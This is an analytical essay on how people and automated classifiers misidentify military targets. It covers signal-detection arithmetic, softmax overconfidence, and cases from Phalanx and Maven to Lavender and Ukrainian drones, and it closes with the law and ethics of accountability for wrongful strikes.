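If a person and a machine each have a sensitivity of 2, averaging their judgments with equal weight raises sensitivity to 2.8. With the criterion halfway between friends and enemies, the error rate falls from 16% to 8%. If the person has a sensitivity of 1 and the machine has 3, averaging still gives 2.8, which is worse than the machine alone. Equal weighting improves on the more sensitive of the two only when the other is at least about 41% as sensitive. Ideal weighting would give √(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the two sensitivities, or about 3.2 in the second case, but the person would have to know how much better the machine is and give its judgment correspondingly more weight.

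The independence of their errors matters even more. If the person and the machine both have a sensitivity of 2 but their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging raises sensitivity only to 2.1. An operator who reads the machine's own display will tend to share its errors, just as the two operators in a Patriot battery tend to share each other's because they see identical displays. An operator with a camera, a telephone line to air traffic control or an up-to-date flight schedule could correct the machine even if the operator were much worse at reading radar data.

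An operator who nearly always agrees with an automated aid adds little to the identification. The operator may have stopped checking, or may be checking carefully and agreeing because the aid is almost always right. The rate of agreement alone does not show which, but a trainer can find out by inserting known errors and seeing whether the operator catches them.

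## How does an automated classifier identify a target, and does it err less than a person?

An automated identification aid uses a target classifier, which is software that assigns a detected object to a class. Engineers either write the classification rules or train a model on examples. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, military decision software started with hand-written rules in the 1970s, and developers have since moved towards training on data. They also argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. This is true of target classifiers, because a gun that follows written rules and a drone that recognises images fail in different ways.

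### Rules written in advance

A rule-based classifier, such as the one in the Phalanx, compares measurements with fixed limits. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its radar measures an object's range, speed and direction. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, and whether it could hit the ship. It treats an object that passes every check as a target, and in automatic mode the gun fires without an operator's approval. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so a working transponder does not protect a friendly aircraft.

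Aegis ships use a wider set of rules, which officers write in advance as "doctrine statements". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes them in his book *Army of None* (2018). A statement can combine speed, altitude, course, range and IFF reply, and depending on the settings, a match can either alert an operator or launch a missile. Suppose a statement covers anything below 3,000 feet that flies faster than 400 knots straight at the ship and gives no IFF reply. Many cruise missiles fit, but so does a fighter returning to its carrier with a broken transponder. Raising the minimum speed to 500 knots would exclude most returning fighters, but also the slower missiles.

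Anyone with access to such rules can read them, so after a mistake investigators can find the condition that caused the misidentification. The British inquiry did this when it criticised Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles.

The rules can also be too narrow to tell apart two objects that any lookout could distinguish. On 17 September 1994, the Phalanx on the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung shot down a Learjet during an exercise off Taitung, killing the four civilians aboard. The jet was towing the gun's intended target, and both were approaching the ship at about 250 knots, with the jet in front. The jet also met the gun's criteria for a target, so the crew had to keep the gun from firing until the jet had flown past, but the gun opened fire 3.9 seconds too early.

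The captain had ordered automatic mode because he worried, with some reason, about firing too late. The towing company had shortened the cable to about 10,000 feet, from the usual 13,000 to 15,000, because there were mountains close to the shore. At 250 knots, the target was about 24 seconds behind the jet, instead of the usual 31 to 36.

The crew were supposed to enable the gun only after the pilot reported that he was overhead ("on top"). Instead, the ship's controller told the pilot to "prepare on top", the pilot answered "OK, ready", and the weapons officer took this as the report. The captain had posted no lookout to watch the jet. Nobody was using the remote panel in the combat information centre, so the captain could not use its button to stop the gun.

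Taiwan's investigators blamed a series of human errors, and people did make many. But the arrangement itself was probably at fault, because two navies made much the same mistake within two years. In June 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer, the Yugiri, shot down a US Navy A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both of the aircraft's crew ejected safely. The gun's rules could not distinguish the towing aircraft from the target, so people had to supply that distinction by radio within seconds.

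### How an image becomes a class

Engineers train a learned classifier by giving it thousands of labelled images, sounds or radar signals and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained classifier has no list of limits that a person could read. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report from a Washington research centre, divides automatic target recognition into detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. Classification produces a score for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the highest percentage is above a threshold that people have chosen, the system reports that class or attacks the object.

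Take a model with only three classes, tank, truck and decoy, and point its camera at an ambulance. Suppose the scores come out as 4, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in "tank" = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94

Suppose a classifier whose only classes are tanks, trucks and decoys is given an image of something else and reports a tank with 94% confidence. The softmax function divides all the confidence among the classes the model has, so the 94% means only that the image resembled the training tanks much more than the trucks or decoys. It is meaningless as a probability that the object is a tank, because the correct answer was not among the model's options.

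Softmax also discards the strength of the resemblance. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 have the same spacing as 4, 1 and 0, so they also give 94%, even though the image may have resembled nothing in the training set. Engineers can catch some of these cases by having the system answer "unknown" when the highest raw score is low. That would not catch the ambulance if its score of 4 is as high as a real tank's. Engineers could add an "ambulance" class, but they will always fail to anticipate some other object, such as a tractor with a raised bucket.

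The more readily a system answers "unknown", the more real tanks it will fail to report. The answer also protects the ambulance only if the rules forbid firing at unknown objects. Weapons free allows such fire, so under that rule an "unknown" answer from even a very careful classifier would not protect the ambulance.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the objects it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should have the correct label. Engineers test this by grouping the classifier's answers on test images by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group.

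Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They reduced this overconfidence by dividing all the scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the ambulance's scores by 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the confidence in "tank" from 94% to 74%. "Tank" is still the top class, so this method corrects no wrong labels. It makes the confidence more realistic, but only in conditions like those of the test images that the engineers used to choose the number.

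Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental US Air Force model for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. The model had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its stated confidence was 90%.

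If these figures apply to each reported missile, about 75 of every 100 reports would be wrong, while a user who believed the stated confidence would expect ten to be wrong. If a report has a 90% chance of being right, firing is the better choice unless a false engagement is more than nine times as bad as a missed threat. At 25%, firing is better only if a missed threat is more than three times as bad as a false engagement.

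Simpson said the failure was "not the algorithm's fault", because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. That is fair, but it doesn't help an operator who has only the 90% figure to go on. The right data are also hard to get. A car company can film pedestrians from every angle, but the Air Force cannot do the same with Chinese and Russian missiles. Developers increasingly use artificial images to make up for the missing data, but these help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will record in use.

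This was one test of one prototype five years ago, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it does not establish how often fielded systems fail. Users most need a warning when conditions are unfamiliar, and the test shows that they cannot rely on a confidence figure to provide one.

### What the Maven figures can and cannot show

The best-known comparison of a military classifier with people comes from Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released newer figures.

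Earlier versions had done worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has covered Maven closely. Special operations troops in Somalia first received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. Later it helped them occasionally, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. So a classifier that makes more mistakes than people can still help if it makes different mistakes.

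Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% are hard to interpret. If they are the shares of real targets that each found, they do not show how often each mistook a harmless object for a target. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts wrongly reported 10% of harmless objects as targets and Maven 1%. The analysts' sensitivity would then be about 2.3 and Maven's about 2.6, so Maven would be better at telling targets from other objects despite its lower score. If the false alarm rates were reversed, the analysts would be much better. There is also no figure for analysts in bad weather to compare with Maven's, and people see less in snow too.

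People also make identification errors. In a US Army test reproduced by Army Study Guide, an unofficial training site, a soldier can pass by naming 28 of 40 combat vehicles (70%), so the Army accepts soldiers who get three in ten wrong. This is the pass mark, not the average score, and the test requires exact designations.

The 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven for targeting, retests its algorithms every 90 days. A general told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the software labels an object, for example as a tank, and an analyst, with someone standing over him, confirms or rejects the label. He said the results improve with every test. However, the test measures agreement with an analyst who already knows the software's answer, and experiments show that people change their judgments to match a machine's. A stronger test would use objects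 whose identity was established independently.

A more recent army experiment has a different weakness. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the commander of the 4th Infantry Division says his soldiers spent the week before training a model to recognise tanks using "hulks", the old vehicles that the division shoots at on its own range. This is sensible preparation for a demonstration, but success on familiar wrecks is poor evidence that the model can recognise camouflaged tanks in another country. In a war, a model trained on wrecks might also identify them as targets, and the army would waste missiles on them.

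All these figures measure how well a system recognises objects. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven's language models help to draw up target lists, and an accuracy rate for spotting tanks does not apply to that task. At Minab, the records had mislabelled the building for years.

### Reports from Ukraine

Much of what people call AI targeting in Ukraine involves little identification. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes machine vision as software that stores an image of a target and locks on to it, even if it moves. If a pilot has chosen the target, the software only has to follow it through jamming. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That figure measures whether drones reach their targets, so a drone that follows the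 wrong truck still counts as a success.

Some drones recognise objects themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones analyse live video in the last part of the flight to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). This is an official claim, given without an error rate.

Manufacturers disagree about how well automated classifiers handle camouflage. CSIS, which relied largely on interviews with officials and manufacturers, writes that AI can expose decoys and camouflaged targets by picking up distinctions that people miss. But CSIS also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles, because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of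 the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets in the open, but his company always leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, has the most impressive figure, a false positive rate of 1.6%, but CSIS reports it without defining the term. The rate is excellent if it means that 1.6% of alerts are false. It could also mean that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alert, in which case a station that hears 1,000 harmless sounds, such as lorries and tractors, for every drone would produce 16 false alarms per drone. Even that might be tolerable, because Ukrainian forces use the alerts to decide when to switch on a radar, and an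 unnecessary radar search harms nobody. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week of recordings before they can train the model to recognise it.

In July 2026, a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Operators sent it to a particular petrol station, and its software took over for the last part of the flight, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, and a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by The San Juan Daily Star said the training took place in virtual reality.

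Misidentification does not seem to have caused these deaths. The software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and hit a building on the way to them. Its builders had chosen civilian property as the target class, so a better classifier would have made the weapon more dangerous to civilians. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous weapons, against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* (2026) reports a former defence minister's statement that those tests killed no civilians, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

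Ukrainian soldiers often cannot tell whose drone is overhead and shoot it down or jam it to be safe, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"* (2026). A manager at a Ukrainian drone maker called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He did not think the soldiers were wrong. They can be killed if they hesitate, whereas a mistake only loses a cheap drone. A classifier that recognised friendly drones even 80% of the time might be a great improvement there, though it would be too inaccurate for protecting airliners.

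### Lavender and the classification of people

Recognising a person as an enemy fighter is harder than recognising a tank, because fighters may look like everyone else. The best-known attempt to automate this is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

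According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The developers trained it on data about known members. It searched the rest of the population for similar features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

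The army denied much of this. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts contradict each other on what the software did and how carefully people reviewed its results. The officers spoke anonymously, and no outside body has inspected the system. But six people with direct experience gave broadly consistent accounts, and the army has not published records of its reviews that could refute them.

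If 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, 3,700 people were misidentified. Because militants are a small minority of the population of about 2.2 million, a classifier can make that many mistakes while being wrong about fewer than one in 500 people who are not militants. The 10% figure may be too low for much of the war. Officers said that commanders changed the score at which a person became a target according to how many targets they wanted, and each time they lowered it they would have let in weaker matches. The error rate in a sample that staff checked at one threshold therefore doesn't establish the rate at another.

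Checking someone's sex catches only the cases in which the software has picked a woman. The officers listed more typical mistakes that nobody can rule out in 20 seconds, such as picking a militant's relative, a man with the same name as a militant, someone who had acquired a militant's old phone, or a police officer or civil defence worker whose communications resembled a militant's.

Reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. A hundred analysts spending an hour on each person would have needed about six and a half weeks. That is a long time in a war, but an army that wanted to review the names properly could have done it, or at least marked fewer people.

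The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample counted such employees as linked to Hamas, they would have marked the software's output as correct even when it repeated the mistake in its training data. Even correctly identifying someone as a member does not by itself settle whether an attack on them is lawful.

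None of this shows that Lavender made more mistakes than human analysts would have. That comparison requires the error rate of the slower process it replaced, which nobody has published.

### Fatigue, speed, context and doubt

Software does not tire, so it applies the same thresholds at four in the morning as at noon, while people who have missed a night's sleep become more likely to press a button when they should hold back. The software's sensors are less consistent, as Maven's results in bad weather suggest.

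A machine is also much faster than a person. In a US Air Force exercise, staff officers produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the exercise tested planning, not identification. But speed could improve identification if people used the time saved to check more evidence.

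With faster software, militaries may prefer to attack more targets. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models, and that the ability to verify targets was eroding. At 5,000 a day, a new target comes up about every 17 seconds. Suppose people misidentify 5% of 1,000 targets and software misidentifies 2% of 5,000. The software has a lower error rate but makes 100 mistakes, while people make 50.

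People can still judge context better than a classifier, which works only with the data it receives. A classifier might recognise a man and a stick with a white cloth but have no class for surrender. People understand surrender without training, but a frightened person may not act on that understanding. The soldiers at Shejaiya shot a man who was carrying a white cloth.

People can also doubt a confident answer for reasons unrelated to the sensor. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest reliability rating, that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The software could not consider American strategy. It would be unwise to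 count on such doubt, though, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had similar reasons to doubt the missiles on their screens but fired anyway.

### The same mistake in every unit

When 100 launchers use the same model, they share its errors. Suppose a new antenna changes the outline of a friendly aircraft, and each of 100 separate crews would have a 5% chance of misidentifying it. About five crews would get it wrong. If the change causes the model to misidentify the aircraft, all 100 launchers get it wrong, at least when the aircraft looks much the same to each of them. The model might still make fewer mistakes overall, for example if it misidentifies only 3% of aircraft, but its mistakes would occur on many launchers at once.

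A second opinion is also a poor safeguard against shared errors. A second launcher with the same software and a similar view will probably confirm the mistake, as a second Patriot battery did before the F/A-18 was shot down. The U.S. Army's *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* (2020) reports Army researchers' conclusion that disagreement might be the key to correct identification when people identify armoured vehicles together, but two copies of one model that receive the same image will normally agree.

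On the other hand, engineers who find the fault can correct every unit with one update, while an army that finds a common human mistake has to retrain its crews one by one, and again when they move to other jobs. People's errors are also less independent than in the example. A single briefing or an order to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy can lead a whole fleet to make the same mistake.

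### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known argument that machines could identify targets better than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might come to behave better than soldiers do, without claiming they would be perfect. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person. It also need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, and Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example of the effects.

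The Vincennes case partly supports him. Software that read the ship's own altitude data would not have reported that the climbing airliner was diving. But if it had also been programmed with the standing order about tracks from Iran, it would have labelled the airliner an assumed enemy, as the crew did.

Arkin argues that a robot has less need than a soldier to fire in self-defence. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, while a robot can wait until somebody shoots at it, because its owner would lose only a machine. The robot can therefore require stronger evidence before firing (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms), so it would hit fewer innocent people even if it were no better than a soldier at telling them from enemies. This argument works for a ground robot searching a house, but not for Phalanx or Patriot, because the people who would die if those weapons waited are on the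 ship or in the base being defended. It also depends on commanders choosing to make the robot wait.

Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports bolder claims by members of the Maven team. One, who had witnessed a friendly fire incident in 2011, argued that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that "The machine can't be worse than a human." The Air Force's missile model was correct about a quarter of the time, which suggests that a machine can be worse. Another team member wrote that the ten people killed by the US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Maven had reached the drone's cameras sooner. An object detector might well have flagged the child who was visible two minutes before launch. It would probably not have cleared the driver, because the labels "car", "man" and "container" would all have been correct, and the analysts' mistake was about what was in the containers.

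A more modest hope is that software could catch clerical mistakes like the one at Minab. Some targeting experts want automated comparisons between target lists and public maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026). Software suits this task because checking thousands of entries against a map is tedious for people, and the software would only have to flag entries for a person to recheck.

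### The critics, and what would settle it

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, argued that robots lacked the sensors and vision to tell civilians from combatants, and that the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. His argument about vision has since lost some of its force, at least for vehicles in plain view, but his argument about definitions still holds. International law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether someone is taking a direct part depends on what they are doing and why, and lawyers disagree about difficult cases.

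In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. It argued that a soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might register only people running and guns. A present-day model that could interpret whole scenes might do better than Human Rights Watch expected, and a soldier might do worse. The example shows that the task is hard, but not whether a soldier or a machine would make more mistakes.

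A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. A faster and more accurate system may encourage commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians live.

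Testing could settle part of the dispute. People and software would have to identify the same objects from the same sensor data within the same time limit, with testers establishing independently what each object was. The test should include many harmless objects, bad weather, decoys, and things absent from the training data. Testers should report missed targets and false alarms separately. They should also record whether people and software make mistakes on the same objects, because if they mostly do, a person checking the software will correct few of its errors.

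Showing that a system rarely attacks harmless objects takes a very large test. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Testers would need about 3,000 harmless aircraft without a mistake to show that the system fires on fewer than one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it fires on fewer than one in 100,000. Simulations can supply that many trials, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulations are. Armies could add records from the field if they counted every object that a system or a crew assessed, including those that nobody attacked, and later investigated what a random sample of them had been.

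When the targets are people, the testers would first have to agree on who counts as a lawful target. Arkin's supporters and critics could watch the same footage of a man carrying a rifle in a village and disagree about whether he is one. Until they agree on that, no error rate for the machine or the soldier will resolve their argument.

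## Who answers for a misidentification, and does a classifier change that?

Few mistaken attacks lead to a criminal conviction. The law of war punishes people who deliberately attack civilians, and a crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter jet has not done so deliberately. The state may still owe the families money, and an officer may still lose a career, but those outcomes follow different rules and depend a good deal on politics. A classifier makes it harder to find a person whose judgement failed, but someone chose to rely on it, and that choice can also be careless.

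### What an attacker has to check

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977 and has more than 170 parties. Under its Article 57, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it turns out not to be. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and other circumstances. The article therefore requires less of a crew with one minute than of planners with weeks, such as those who put the school at Minab on a target list. It requires "all reasonable precautions" in fighting at sea or in the air, which the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty describes as a slightly less demanding standard.

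Under Article 50, a person is considered a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. That rule is hard to apply to an unidentified radar track, because nobody yet knows whether the object is normally civilian.

Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, armies could hardly fire on anything. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the article does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. A human crew can fire without specifying how much doubt it accepts, but someone has to set a numerical threshold for a classifier. An army that lets software fire at 90% confidence has decided to accept a one-in-ten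 chance that the target is something else, and the real chance is higher if the software is overconfident.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but for years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumed anyone to be a civilian. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is closer to the protocol, but information can indicate that a target is military and still leave considerable doubt.

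### When a mistake is a crime, and when a state must pay

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional. A mistake of fact excuses the attacker if it removes that intention, so an honest belief that the target was military can be a defence even if it was foolish. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter, holding in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness could be enough to convict. A gunner who fires without caring whether the target is an airliner might therefore have been guilty before that tribunal but not under the Rome Statute.

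The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute and tries its soldiers under its own military law. For many offences under that law, a mistake is a defence only if it is both honest and reasonable. Carelessness can also be the offence itself, as in dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. This allowed the Air Force to bring charges after its pilots shot down Black Hawk helicopters in 1994.

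Command responsibility doesn't cover most misidentifications. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an operator who was honestly mistaken may not have committed a crime. Software can't commit one either, so a commander who relies on a classifier can be guilty only of his own acts, such as recklessly ordering fire on everything it labelled hostile.

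States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. A state answers for its armed forces even if a soldier disobeyed orders, and nobody has to find a guilty individual first, so Iran could not escape liability for Flight 752 by proving the missile operator broke procedure. But the state must have broken a rule, and if its forces did everything feasible and still misidentified the target, it can argue that they complied with Article 57. Aviation law gives families a firmer basis for a claim, because a Chicago Convention clause in force since 1998 bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake excuses a state under that clause too.

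### What happened afterwards

| Case | Person sanctioned | Court ruling | Compensation | Admission by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (290 dead) | Nobody | US appeals court dismissed the families' suit; Iran's case at the International Court of Justice ended in a settlement | $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims | The US admitted firing and expressed regret, but denied legal liability |
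| Black Hawks, 1994 (26 dead) | Several officers reprimanded or admonished; five barred from flying duties for at least three years | One court martial, which acquitted | $100,000 for each foreign victim's family | Yes |
| Patriots, 2003 (3 dead) | Nobody, as far as is public | No criminal trial | No public settlement | Yes, for both aircraft |
| MH17, 2014 (298 dead) | Three men sentenced to life in their absence | Dutch court convicted them of murder; European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible | More than €16 million awarded against the three | Russia denies involvement |
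| Flight 752, 2020 (176 dead) | Ten members of the Iranian military, with a longest sentence of 13 years | Iranian military court convicted them; a Canadian court called the attack terrorism | Iran offered $150,000 per victim; the Canadian court awarded C$107 million to relatives of six | Yes, after three days of denial |
| Gettysburg, 2024 (no deaths) | Undisclosed; the captain finished a normal tour | No public trial | None known | Yes |

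The US Navy treated the captain of the Vincennes, who fired, more leniently than the captain of the Stark, who did not. Will Rogers, the Vincennes's captain, later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, dropped a proposed letter of censure for one of the ship's air defence officers. The Stark's captain left the service with a reprimand. These were only two cases, though, and the facts differed.

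Iraq later paid about $27 million to the families of those killed on the Stark. Governments often make such payments without admitting that they broke the law, so the families get some compensation and the government avoids setting a precedent.

The families of the people aboard Iran Air 655 also sued the companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against both the companies and the government. It held that in combat, nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military directs force against, even if it does so by mistake. Unless another court departs from this ruling, the families of people misidentified by a target classifier are unlikely to win a lawsuit against its maker in an American court.

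An Iranian court gave the heaviest sentence for the downing of Flight 752 to the commander of the missile system. Relatives of the dead rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. The following year, a court in Ontario found that Ukraine International Airlines had been negligent in letting the flight leave Tehran that morning, although the airline had no part in identifying the target.

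Punishment has been just as uneven after strikes on ground targets. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, though it offered condolence payments.

#### Did the Navy remove the Gettysburg's captain?

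Captain Justin Hodges handed over the Gettysburg at the end of a normal tour and was not dismissed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that he was "relieved from his post" in January 2025, which sounds like a dismissal, but in the Navy an incoming captain relieves the outgoing one at every change of command. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word in this sense and records that Hodges had commanded the ship since February 2023, almost two years.

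Navy officials told Military.com that the handover was on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), although the timing of the ceremony, 39 days after the shootdown, looks suspicious. The Washington Times also describes a standard two-year tour. When the Navy removes a captain, it tends to give the reason. In its December 2025 release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command said that the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman lost his post because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", but it did not say this about Hodges.

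He may have received some other penalty. The same release mentions "appropriate accountability actions" without saying who faced them.

#### The mistake that did not help in The Hague

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko, for their part in obtaining and using the missile system. It acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he had contributed.

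The court thought it likely that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft. Only lawful combatants may shoot down enemy military aircraft, so this mistake could have been a good defence for soldiers in a war between two armies. But Russia denied that the separatists were part of its forces, so the court treated the defendants as civilians under ordinary criminal law. A civilian who shoots down a military aircraft and kills its crew also commits murder, so confusing one aircraft with another did not remove the intention to kill.

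None of the three convicted men fired the missile. Investigators suspended their work in 2023 without publicly establishing who was in the launcher. The Dutch court therefore punished the men for supplying a weapon to others who would decide what to shoot at. The ruling would be hard to apply to an official who fields a classifier for a regular army, because members of a regular army normally do have combatant privilege.

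### One wrong label, four people

Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 2000s about whether automation leaves nobody to blame for some deaths. An invented case makes their positions easier to compare. A missile battery protects a naval base against drones. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that its trained classifier labels an attack drone with at least 90% confidence. One evening the classifier labels a small air ambulance an attack drone with 94% confidence, and the battery fires, killing the four people aboard.

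- **The developer** had no radar recordings of small propeller aircraft flying low, and said so in the documentation.
- **The tester** ran 3,000 harmless flights past the system without a false alarm. She noted on page 40 of her report that none of them had been a small aircraft at low altitude.
- **The commander** read a two-page summary that left this out. He switched on automatic mode during a raid and left it on for six weeks afterwards.
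- **The operator** had 12 seconds to override the shot. Her screen showed the label and the percentage, and she had no link to air traffic control.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a just war requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and he considers three candidates when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmer cannot fairly be blamed for choices the system was built to make for itself, especially after warning users about its limits. The commanding officer did not control those choices either, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less its behaviour follows from the officer's orders. The machine did choose, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility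 for what they do. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

But in the ambulance case, the commander looks much more responsible than Sparrow's argument implies. The 3,000 clean test flights showed only that the error rate was probably below one in 1,000. If 200 harmless aircraft passed the base each week, 1,200 passed it in those six weeks. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong shot would be about 70%. The commander could have known that he was running a serious risk of killing someone, even though he could not have known that the victim would be an ambulance. After the raid, he had little reason to run that risk.

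If the tests had included small aircraft, the commander had used automatic mode only for the hour of the raid, and the classifier had failed because of a new antenna that nobody could have expected to matter, no one would have been careless and there would be a gap in responsibility. But a well-trained human crew could also make a reasonable mistake and leave nobody to blame. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that killed the two airmen in the Tornado. Sparrow could answer that there was at least a crew to question, whose reasons others could examine and reject. That is a real difference, although it gives the families less than his argument implies. If armies leave more identifications to software, there will be more deaths of this kind unless the software makes far fewer mistakes.

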